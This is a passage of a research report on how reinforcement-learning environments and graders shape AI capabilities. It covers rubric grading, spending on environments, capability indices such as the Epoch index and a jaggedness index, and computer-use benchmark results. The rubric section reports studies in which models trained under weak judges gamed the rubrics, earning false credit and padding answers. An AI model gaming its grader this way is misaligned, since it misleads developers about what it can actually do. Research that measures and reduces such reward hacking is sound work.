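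In biology, the largest cost is the attempts themselves. At $500 an experiment, a group of 64 attempts costs $32,000, about 67 times what Erdil and colleagues estimated for a group of long software attempts. If the success rate is 2%, there is a 27% chance that all 64 fail. Kourabi and Patel describe two ways to reduce the cost. Agents can test ideas in simulators before anyone runs an experiment, and a grader can reward individual steps instead of waiting days for the final result. Both bring back the risk that the agent gets better at using the simulator or earning the step rewards without getting better at biology.

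### Grading without an answer key

Developers increasingly grade open-ended work with a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a weight for each. A judging model reads the attempt and marks each criterion as met or unmet. In the simplest version,

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for a memo to a company's board gives 5 points for using the right sales forecast, 3 for naming the decisions the board must take and 2 for staying under two pages. A short memo with the right forecast but no decisions scores 7/10 = 0.7, and the training program can use that number directly in GRPO's formula. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats the ordinary verifiable task as a special case, a rubric with a single criterion that software can check.

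Rubrics make it possible to train on legal memos, medical advice and research summaries, which have no single right answer. They can also help in subjects where answers can be checked. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which training with both exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than training with either alone.

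Good grading criteria are hard to write. *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026), from the start-up Paper Instruments, gives the example of a board memo that must separate what the board can approve now from what still needs a lawyer's clearance. If a criterion requires a particular phrase from the model answer, good memos that use other words fail. If it requires only "a useful forecast update for the board", memos that leave out half the message pass. The company found that having experts write enough good tasks was too costly to scale, so it generated them with software. It claims that training on these tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations raised an existing open model's scores by an average of 4.1 points on six benchmarks, though it measured this itself and has a commercial interest in the result.

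Even a well-written criterion needs a judge that applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. They trained it once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, keeping all other settings the same. A panel of three leading models checked the judges' marks. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

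At regular intervals during training, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share of false credit rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% across both subjects and didn't rise. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, gave credit for points the answers never stated, or accepted text on the right topic that lacked the specific claim.

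A second problem remained even with a better judge. When the researchers asked strong judges to compare answers without the rubric, the judges preferred the model as it was before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubrics' criteria could be met by including something, so the model could raise its score by adding material. A developer can pay to reduce a judge's errors, but even a judge that follows the rubric perfectly will ignore whatever the rubric leaves out.

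In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer small model, Qwen3-8B. On hard medical questions, the training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%. The score from a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much to run, peaked at 31% after 240 training steps and then fell. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. They then left out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single shortcut would always be rewarded. With about half of each rubric left out, the score fell 16.4 points instead.

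Most of the researchers on both teams worked at Scale AI, which sells training data. The company has little to gain from showing that rubrics fail, though it may benefit if buyers conclude that they need more carefully written ones. The experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than leading models, and the weak judge dates from 2024. Developers in late 2026 have better judges, but they also train models that are better at finding a judge's mistakes, so the results don't give an error rate for commercial training. They still show why a rising score on a rubric is weaker evidence of improvement than a rising score on a good set of software tests.

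A judge's scores can also be useless for training even when they aren't wrong. In one environment described by the Agentic AI Foundation, a model writes code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. Simple checks on the shapes rewarded the model for drawing a bicycle even when it hadn't learned to draw the pelican, and a judging model that looked at the picture gave too little useful signal to fix this. In another project, on painting, the software gave a score of zero whenever the grader crashed, so the training program counted crashes as bad paintings.

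### How much developers spend

Estimates of total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a report by the technology publication The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three to five times into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from $90 million would bring that to only $450 million. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first is spending under discussion and the second is an investor's estimate of actual contracts.

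The investor has a stake in this market. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Wing VC and insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped fund the environment vendor Bespoke Labs. According to Wu, individual researchers from those three companies have also invested in Halluminate. Some employees of companies that buy environments therefore gain when the vendors do well.

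Either figure is small beside the cost of computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. Environments can still be the binding constraint even when developers spend little on them. A developer can order more chips in bulk, but if good task builders are scarce, extra money may buy mainly bad environments. Low spending could therefore mean either that developers don't value more environments or that they want many more than anyone can supply.

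### Why mathematics and coding came first

The nature of the tasks explains fairly well where this kind of training started. Kourabi and Patel write that it began with mathematics because the problems are easy to grade, and most need no simulated software. Coding had tests, a huge public record of bug fixes, and paying customers. We don't need to assume that developers overlooked an equally cheap domain at that stage.

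Low cost doesn't explain what developers did next. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that mathematics might be shrinking as a training domain, though developers would have kept buying it if they were choosing the cheapest tasks. A founder expected office workflows to "explode" in 2026 because developers concentrate on what is valuable and what they can measure. By October, according to Wu, four of the five leading American developers of closed models were buying Halluminate's finance environments. Wu was describing his own customers, but his account fits the interviewees' predictions.

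Developers have also made different choices. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic concentrated on code before expanding into computer use and biology, while OpenAI spent more in total and spread it over more areas. Google doesn't need to build copies of spreadsheet and document software because it owns widely used versions, but it devoted comparatively little computing to this stage of training. Spending on photography, music and design had also begun to rise. If the nature of the tasks determined the order in which developers took up domains, their choices should be more alike.

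Money can remove some obstacles to training that look natural. For example, the public internet lacks records of office work, and data companies are now trying to buy them. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the start-up micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in 12 months on companies' internal records, from which it builds environments. It offers from $100,000 to more than $1 million per company. *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026) reports that micro1 also bid $12.5 million for the records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, trying to outbid Google. Such records can make a simulated office realistic, but someone still has to decide which of the recorded decisions were good.

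Other companies can block access too. Amazon has shut most AI agents out of its site, and Google has made it harder to collect data from products such as Gmail. A developer who wants to train a shopping agent may therefore have to build a copy of the shop, even if the task is easy to grade.

For routine office work, the prices support the view that developers' priorities caused much of the delay. The highest task price that interviewees reported, $20,000, was for complex software engineering, and none described office tasks as priced above the normal range. Laboratory biology fits the rival view better, because each attempt costs far more and takes far longer. Open-ended professional writing lies between the two. Developers can buy tasks and rubrics for it, but the grades become less trustworthy as training goes on.

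Market prices probably make untrained domains look easier to train in than they are, because prices exist only for environments that somebody managed to build and sell. A domain where every attempt to build a grader failed would have no market price.

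## What measured capability profiles show

Prices indicate where developers could train cheaply, but not whether their models became stronger there. To find that out, researchers have to put very different scores on a common scale. Some compare each of a model's scores with people's scores, while others compare models only with one another, and the two methods give quite different results.

### An index of jaggedness

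Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, start from people. They convert each of a model's scores into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails a human group:

z = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

They then clip the z-scores at a limit, for example 3 and −3, so that one wildly superhuman result can't swamp the rest. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores over all *N* tasks:

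*J* = √[ (1/*N*) × sum of (z − mean z)² ]

A model that is equally far above or below people on every task gets a *J* of 0, however good or bad it is.

The worked example uses AIME 2025, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.

| Model | Test | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z |
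|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores. It is (1.99 + 1.02)/2 ≈ 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. By this measure the newer model is smoother, because it improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics.

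Some of that smoothing was inevitable. The maximum AIME score is 15, which caps z at 2.50, and Gemini 3 Pro was already close to that cap, so almost any further progress on the puzzles narrows the gap. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have a *J* of 0.47, because the puzzles cap z at 1.57.

The choice of tasks matters as much. If the researchers had added two more mathematics contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 1.99 on each, its index would have fallen from 1.50 to 1.30 without any change in the model. Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method, and leave measuring real models to later work.

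The example also compares the model with expert contestants in mathematics but with ordinary people on the puzzles. If the mathematics baseline were instead ordinary adults, who answered half an AIME question correctly on average with a standard deviation of one question (both figures are invented), Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics would be 12.7. The clip would cut that to 3, and *J* would be 2.01 instead of 1.50. Without the clip, *J* would be 6.86.

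The rival explanation that AI looks uneven because it is compared with people is therefore partly right, since the size of the unevenness depends heavily on which people researchers choose. The direction depends less on that choice, as Gemini 2.5 Pro does better at mathematics than at the puzzles relative to either baseline.

Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks may make models more jagged, and that more or different pretraining data may make them smoother. This is still a hypothesis, which a developer could test by computing the index before and after each stage of training.

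### Putting every benchmark on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index leaves people out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. Each model gets one number for its capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

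A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI.

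Few models have been tested on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A fitting program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still get comparable capability estimates if other models' scores link their benchmarks, much as two chess players who have never played each other can have comparable ratings.

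Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry reported a Bayesian revision in November 2026, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The revised method estimates a range of plausible values for each number instead of looking for the single best set. Epoch AI publishes the average of each range with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value, if the statistical model is right. The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near either end provide little information about its capability. Epoch AI sets the scale, whose units are arbitrary, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

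The revision gives a better idea of how certain a model's position on the scale is, but it still assumes that one scale is enough. This assumption hides the kind of unevenness that Morris and colleagues set out to measure. If every model does badly on something people find easy, the fitting program treats the benchmark as difficult rather than the models as uneven. People and models wouldn't fit on one scale together, because ordinary adults would have to sit below Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain the mathematics results and above it to explain the puzzle results. Models can therefore all be uneven relative to people even when one scale seems to capture nearly all the differences among them.

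### How much one dimension explains

A single capability number for each model explains much of the variation in benchmark scores among models. Ho and colleagues compared the scores predicted from this number with actual scores and found that it accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, since the same scores were used to estimate the capabilities.

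Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* instead uses principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the rest. The first component captured about half the variation. The twelve benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive and fairly even weights, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems). A model that does well on one of these tests therefore tends to do well on the others. The analysis estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, which probably makes the pattern look tidier than it is.

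Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested the idea on six benchmarks and more than 4,000 openly available models from a leaderboard. They compared six statistical structures and chose one with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark. They also used each structure to predict answers left out of the fitting, and measured how often it gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. The structure with only a general ability did so 90% of the time, and adding the separate abilities raised that to 95%. Six unrelated abilities with no general one also reached 95%, but that structure was the worst at explaining why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Most models on this kind of leaderboard are variants of a few base models, so the 4,000 models amount to far fewer independent cases.

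These techniques don't always find a single dimension. On safety benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) needed three factors to explain 77% of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context.

### Broad ability, or training in everything

A strong common factor across scores seems to be evidence against the claim that models are good mainly at what they were trained on. If each skill needed its own environments, we would not expect the scores to rise together.

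Epoch AI's analysis describes two worlds that could produce this result. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want many abilities and developers fund work on all of them. The scores would look much the same in both worlds.

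An invented example shows why. Two developers each release three models, with training budgets of 10, 20 and 30 units. Each unit raises a model's score by one point in either coding or mathematics, and training in one does not improve the other. Developer A spends 60% of each budget on coding, and Developer B spends 60% on mathematics.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| A, first | 6 | 4 |
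| A, second | 12 | 8 |
| A, third | 18 | 12 |
| B, first | 4 | 6 |
| B, second | 8 | 12 |
| B, third | 12 | 18 |

In a principal component analysis of these six models, the first component is the sum of the two scores and captures 78% of the variation. The second is the difference between the scores, which captures the remaining 22% and separates A's models from B's. The first component measures the size of the budget, though an analyst might call it general capability even though the example includes no transfer.

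Real models differ in budget and age too. In Hardy and colleagues' data, about 40% of the variation was linked to model size, and larger models had reliably more of the general ability, although gains with scale on one benchmark sometimes came with worse results on another. The highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a comparison across several years mixes models that differ in nearly every respect. A correlation among models of similar size and date would be more informative.

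The choice of benchmarks also makes a common factor more likely to appear. Eight of the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component test mathematics or some form of programming, the two domains where developers have had good environments longest. Scores on those eight could rise together because developers trained for both domains. The index doesn't average over human work in general. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that even the index's top two models fell short of the standard expected of an employee on Epoch's own work.

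Some of the evidence points the other way. Balrog, a collection of games, and SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, each have a weight of 0.27 in the first component, almost the same as competition mathematics at 0.28. Developers had less commercial reason to train for games or trick questions. If they didn't train for them, the simplest explanation is that abilities carried over from pretraining or from reinforcement learning on other tasks.

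Ho and colleagues also used the index to predict the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bug fixes, predicted the horizon worse than guessing the average. These results would be expected if a broad ability mattered for long tasks and developers had trained towards SWE-bench Verified in particular. But an average of many noisy tests usually predicts better than a single test whether or not this explanation is right, and few models had both kinds of score.

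Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for and see whether its scores follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what developers trained for. Benchmarks that make the best models look bad also attract more attention, so the unusual benchmarks people hear about are a biased sample.

### Where developers' models differ

If developers' choices shape abilities, models from companies with different priorities should have different strengths, even at the same overall level. Epoch AI's second component fits that prediction. It gives positive weights to computer use, simulated office work and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from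 OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

Epoch AI compared the component's size with the sizes of components in random data of the same shape and found it only borderline significant. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, the component fits Kourabi and Patel's independent account of Anthropic's focus on code. It also groups the game Factorio with office work. Unless Anthropic trained for Factorio, this suggests that practice at tasks requiring a series of actions carries over to other such tasks, though not to mathematics or vision.

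Ho and colleagues found something similar in the errors of their own predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability implied, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models beat the prediction and several Claude models fell short. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for work with images. (Google DeepMind paid for the research, and two of its employees took part.)

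Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which make such differences easier to see. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but is weaker elsewhere. Comparing the indices measures unevenness relative to other models, so it needs no human baseline, but it also misses weaknesses that all models have.

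Suppliers see the developers' priorities more directly. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's products for agents and environments. Rane said in February 2026 that he saw "a lot more divergence" than a year earlier, when every developer was trying to build basic intelligence. Some were now focusing on coding, some on business customers and others on consumers. More than half of Scale AI's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. He also said that skills generalise to some extent, but with "fundamental limitations".

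Rane gave no measurements of how far the models had diverged, and Scale AI sells more environments if skills don't generalise. His remarks about customers' priorities are more useful than those about generalisation, because they describe what developers were buying rather than what their models became good at.

This evidence does not single out reinforcement-learning environments as the cause. Two of the five most Claude-like models in Epoch AI's analysis are the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the June version came out before OpenAI's first o1 models. Anthropic may already have been using large-scale reinforcement learning privately, but its choice of pretraining data, or of worked examples to imitate, could equally have made Claude relatively strong at agentic work.

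## What happened to abilities after developers began training for them

Dates can help show which kind of training gave a model an ability. If environments matter, an ability should improve soon after developers start training for it, and should improve more than abilities they did not train for. OpenAI's first reasoning model, GPT-4's chess and desktop software use all provide dates or numbers for checking this.

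### Where o1 improved on GPT-4o

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report, write that OpenAI made it by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. If so, the two models had the same pretraining, and they differ because of what OpenAI did afterwards. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives these scores for one attempt per question:

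| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Share of GPT-4o's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 | 72% |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 20% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% | 9.1 | 29% |
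| MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 | 23% |

The last column accounts for how little room a model already scoring 88% has to improve. By either measure, mathematics and physics improved most. Programming also improved a lot. On problems from the contest site Codeforces, o1 outperformed 89% of human competitors, while GPT-4o outperformed 11%. A version of o1 with further training in programming outperformed 93%.

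OpenAI also asked people to choose between anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. The raters strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing.

This is roughly what Karpathy and Wei would expect, but ease of checking can't explain the three science rows. All the GPQA questions are multiple-choice, so a computer can mark biology as easily as physics, yet o1 made four-fifths fewer errors in physics and only a fifth fewer in biology. Physics questions probably need more calculation, so practice at mathematics may have carried over to them. Alternatively, OpenAI may have trained o1 more on physics, but its announcement doesn't list the training tasks.

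OpenAI also made o1 write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and the model's accuracy rises with the time it spends reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation it uses when it answers, which helps most with problems that take many steps.

### The chess games in GPT-4's training data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, partly supports Karpathy's claim that added data made GPT-4 better at chess. An appendix states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games written as lists of moves. OpenAI kept only games whose players were rated at least 1800, the level of a strong club player. The researchers later used chess puzzles in an experiment and noted that GPT-4's earlier exposure to chess made its score without further training a strong baseline.

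The appendix passage doesn't give the number of games or compare GPT-4's data with GPT-3.5's, so it doesn't show that the games were new to GPT-4 or that they caused the improvement. GPT-4 also had far more pretraining of every kind. OpenAI would have to train the same model without the games to separate the causes.

### Computer use from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots and moving a cursor. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical, because the model needs the count to click in the right place. Anthropic compared the difficulty to models' trouble counting the A's in "banana". Anthropic trained for pixel counting, which had commercial value that letter counting lacked.

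*OSWorld* (2024) tests computer use with 369 tasks in real software. Computer-science students new to both the tasks and the software completed about 72%. Codesota's *Claude Computer Use*, a page that collects test results, lists two scores for the first computer-using Claude, 14.9% and 22.0%. In January 2025 OpenAI released an agent that OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) says combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning. Harshit's *Test Scores of ChatGPT’s All-new Computer-Using Agent “Operator” Might Blow Your Minds* (2025) reports that it scored 38.1%.

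Later scores are for a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.3% and GPT-5.4 at 75%, and by June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the revision probably doesn't explain most of the rise from about 20% to over 80% in 20 months.

The benchmark's developers then wrote much longer tasks. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, up from about two minutes. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts from an email account and a bank website. A new email can change the claim while the agent is working, and it has to ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence.

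Each task has about 27 checkpoints, which give two scores. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines the partial score as the average of the task scores, and the binary score as the share of tasks with full marks. An agent that completes one of two tasks and half of the other gets a partial score of 75% and a binary score of 50%.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a Shanghai developer of computer-using agents, collects results for many models. The table combines some of them with the *OSWorld 2.0* result for Opus 4.8. The testing conditions varied.

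| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, full completion | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-27B | 80.5% | 2.8% | 13.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7% | 14.8% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.2% | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 36.1% | 72.9% |

These models are within six points of one another on the short tasks, but their full-completion scores on the long ones range from 3% to 36%. UI-Venus is a small model that specialises in operating graphical interfaces. Its training seems to have taught it to complete short tasks but not long ones, although its size may also limit it. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents failed mostly because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work, and seldom because they couldn't click or write code.

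Scores on the long tasks have also begun to rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports partial scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 82 tasks that need no internet access. OpenAI credits Astra's professional skills partly to "targeted training for professional environments". Differences of a few points may mean little, though. Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, which has the benchmark's leaderboard, shows two full-completion scores for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, 31.4% and 44.3%.

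The NorthCUA developers published scores between training stages, which show when abilities changed more precisely than a comparison of one company's releases does. Their largest model started from Qwen3.5, an openly available model with 397 billion parameters.

| Stage | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, full completion | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Qwen3.5 model | 62.2% | – | – |
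| After mid-training on computer use | 75.8% | 9.3% | 30.6% |
| After worked examples of long tasks | 85.9% | 27.3% | 63.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.6% | 30.6% | 66.8% |

The mid-training data included more than 100,000 attempts at tasks. The next stage used only about 3,000 attempts, all long and successful, and the full completion rate nearly tripled. Reinforcement learning on a pool of about 2,000 tasks contributed under 3 of the 26 points gained on OSWorld-Verified. It raised the middle-sized NorthCUA model's partial score from 46.3% to 50.1% but left its full completion rate at 18.5%.

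Training for computer use clearly raised computer-use scores here, which supports the weak claim. Most of the improvement came from imitating successful attempts, but the developers needed environments to produce and check those attempts. Reinforcement learning came last, after earlier training had made the easiest gains, so its small share of the improvement doesn't show how much it could have achieved alone. The company took these measurements itself. All six of its benchmarks involve operating or testing software, so they don't show whether abilities it wasn't training stayed the same.

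### Abilities without known training

Trained abilities sometimes generalise further than developers expect. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. The researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude generalised to other programs. This is unusually good evidence because Anthropic knew which programs it had used in training. The new programs still required the same basic actions of reading a screen, clicking and typing, so this is closer to in-domain generalisation than to broad transfer.

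A more striking example is that OpenAI's o3 model can work out where a photograph was taken. Patel and AJ write that o3 was "not explicitly trained for" this, but give no source. They say o3 can zoom in on an image, reason about what it finds, run calculations and reason again. If they are right, o3 combined general skill with tools and knowledge of places from pretraining, and no one had to build an environment for locating photographs.

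o1 also improved on 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. It seems unlikely that OpenAI built separate environments for all 54, and spending longer on each question would help with many of them. But the average gain was under three points, far below those in mathematics.

Outsiders can sometimes confirm that a developer trained for an ability, as with GPT-4 and chess, but they can hardly ever rule this out, because that would require access to everything used to train the model. When announcements describe training in a sentence or two, a developer's silence is weak evidence that it didn't train for an ability. "Untargeted" therefore usually means only that nobody outside the company knows of any targeting.

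### How much a model learns from each attempt

Reinforcement learning may improve a narrower range of abilities than pretraining because it gives a model so little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares the two in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In pretraining, each token gives the model up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits later, when the model can guess most of the text. In pass-or-fail reinforcement learning, a whole attempt gives at most one bit.

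An attempt at a hard mathematics problem takes over 10,000 tokens, so the model gets less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. For agent tasks that take a person over an hour, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, which lowers the limit to 0.000001 bits per token. He estimates that the switch to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

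One bit is also the best case. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the result of an attempt carries on average

information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This equals 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and about 0.14 bits at 2%.

Ord infers that reinforcement learning makes models very good at what they practise without broadening them much. DeepMind's early game-playing systems reached superhuman scores on individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He points out that the recent successes in mathematics and software engineering are "the precise topics that labs chose" for extra training. The public, by contrast, found abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that the developers hadn't known about, and Ord expects fewer such surprises in future.

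His figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, not measurements of how much it does, and he lists several reasons they may mislead. Knowing that a repair worked may be more useful than knowing the next word of a hasty forum comment. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit, though probably not enough to close the gap. Marking all 27 checkpoints of an OSWorld 2.0 task gives at most 27 bits, and Opus 4.8 wrote about 224,000 tokens per task, so that is at most about one bit per 8,000 tokens.

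Developers can partly avoid the limit by training a model to imitate successful attempts, as NorthCUA's developers did, because the model then learns from every token it reproduces. Ord's argument also concerns computing time rather than the number of tasks. Patel and AJ report that one stage of reinforcement learning for the Chinese model Qwen used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, but that choosing and training on them took a lot of computing.

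If Ord is right about breadth, developers' choices of environment matter a great deal, but environments still may not be the main limit on agents' abilities. A training method that let models learn ten times as much from each attempt would make every existing environment more useful, so his argument also supports Dwarkesh Patel's view that the learner is the main problem.

### Spending on environments and the overall trend

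The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no obvious jump so far since spending on training environments surged. Its top score has risen by roughly 14 to 16 points a year since 2024, depending on the dates chosen. We might expect a jump if a lack of good environments had been holding back progress in general.

Greenblatt had argued in Redwood Research's 2025 *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that such a jump was unlikely. He was responding to the claim that developers had so far used poor environments and would leap ahead with good ones. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would continue the trend rather than exceed it. In his account, a steady trend is the sum of many advances that each seem enormous to the people working on them.

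Greenblatt also considers several replies. One is that companies had only just begun to take quality seriously, so most of the benefit was still to come. He answers that the extra effort would be diverted from other work that was nearly as productive. Another is that companies were bungling their training runs and would soon stop. He thinks they will always bungle them to some extent because each run is larger than the last, and that even a fix equivalent to four times the computing power would bring only about half a year of progress.

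A third reply is that AI systems will build environments for their successors and set off a rapid cycle. Greenblatt expected AI's contribution to grow gradually, with no sudden threshold. Agents at Reflection have since built many of Beam's environments, and the index has kept much the same pace, which fits his expectation so far.

But the steady pace is only weak evidence against the strong claim. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy against computing on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the computing by the same amount. If environments have similarly diminishing returns, spending that multiplies every year would produce steady gains even if environments were the scarcest input. The index relies heavily on mathematics and programming, so it could miss gains from new office environments. And a growth rate measured from 2024 can't show whether reinforcement learning raised the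 rate when it arrived. Greenblatt thinks it probably did, somewhat, in 2025.

His point about shifting effort is a more direct challenge. If developers move money to whatever pays best, the return on environments should be close to the return on other research, and no single input would limit progress much more than the others. This assumes that developers can buy more good environments when they want them. There is some reason to doubt that, because some sellers can't produce enough tasks of the required quality.

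Compute, pretraining and demand also changed over the same years. The first computer-using Claude and Opus 4.8 differ in far more than their training for desktop software. Running Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 costs about $72 per task, so part of its score comes from the large amount of compute it uses during the test. Letting it take several actions per step raised its full-completion score from 18.5% to 20.6% with no new training. Demand and existing ability also affect when developers build environments. OpenAI built its computer-using agent on GPT-4o's ability to interpret images, so developers may have built the environments when they did because pretraining had already made the task learnable.

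## Experiments that train on one kind of reasoning problem and test on others

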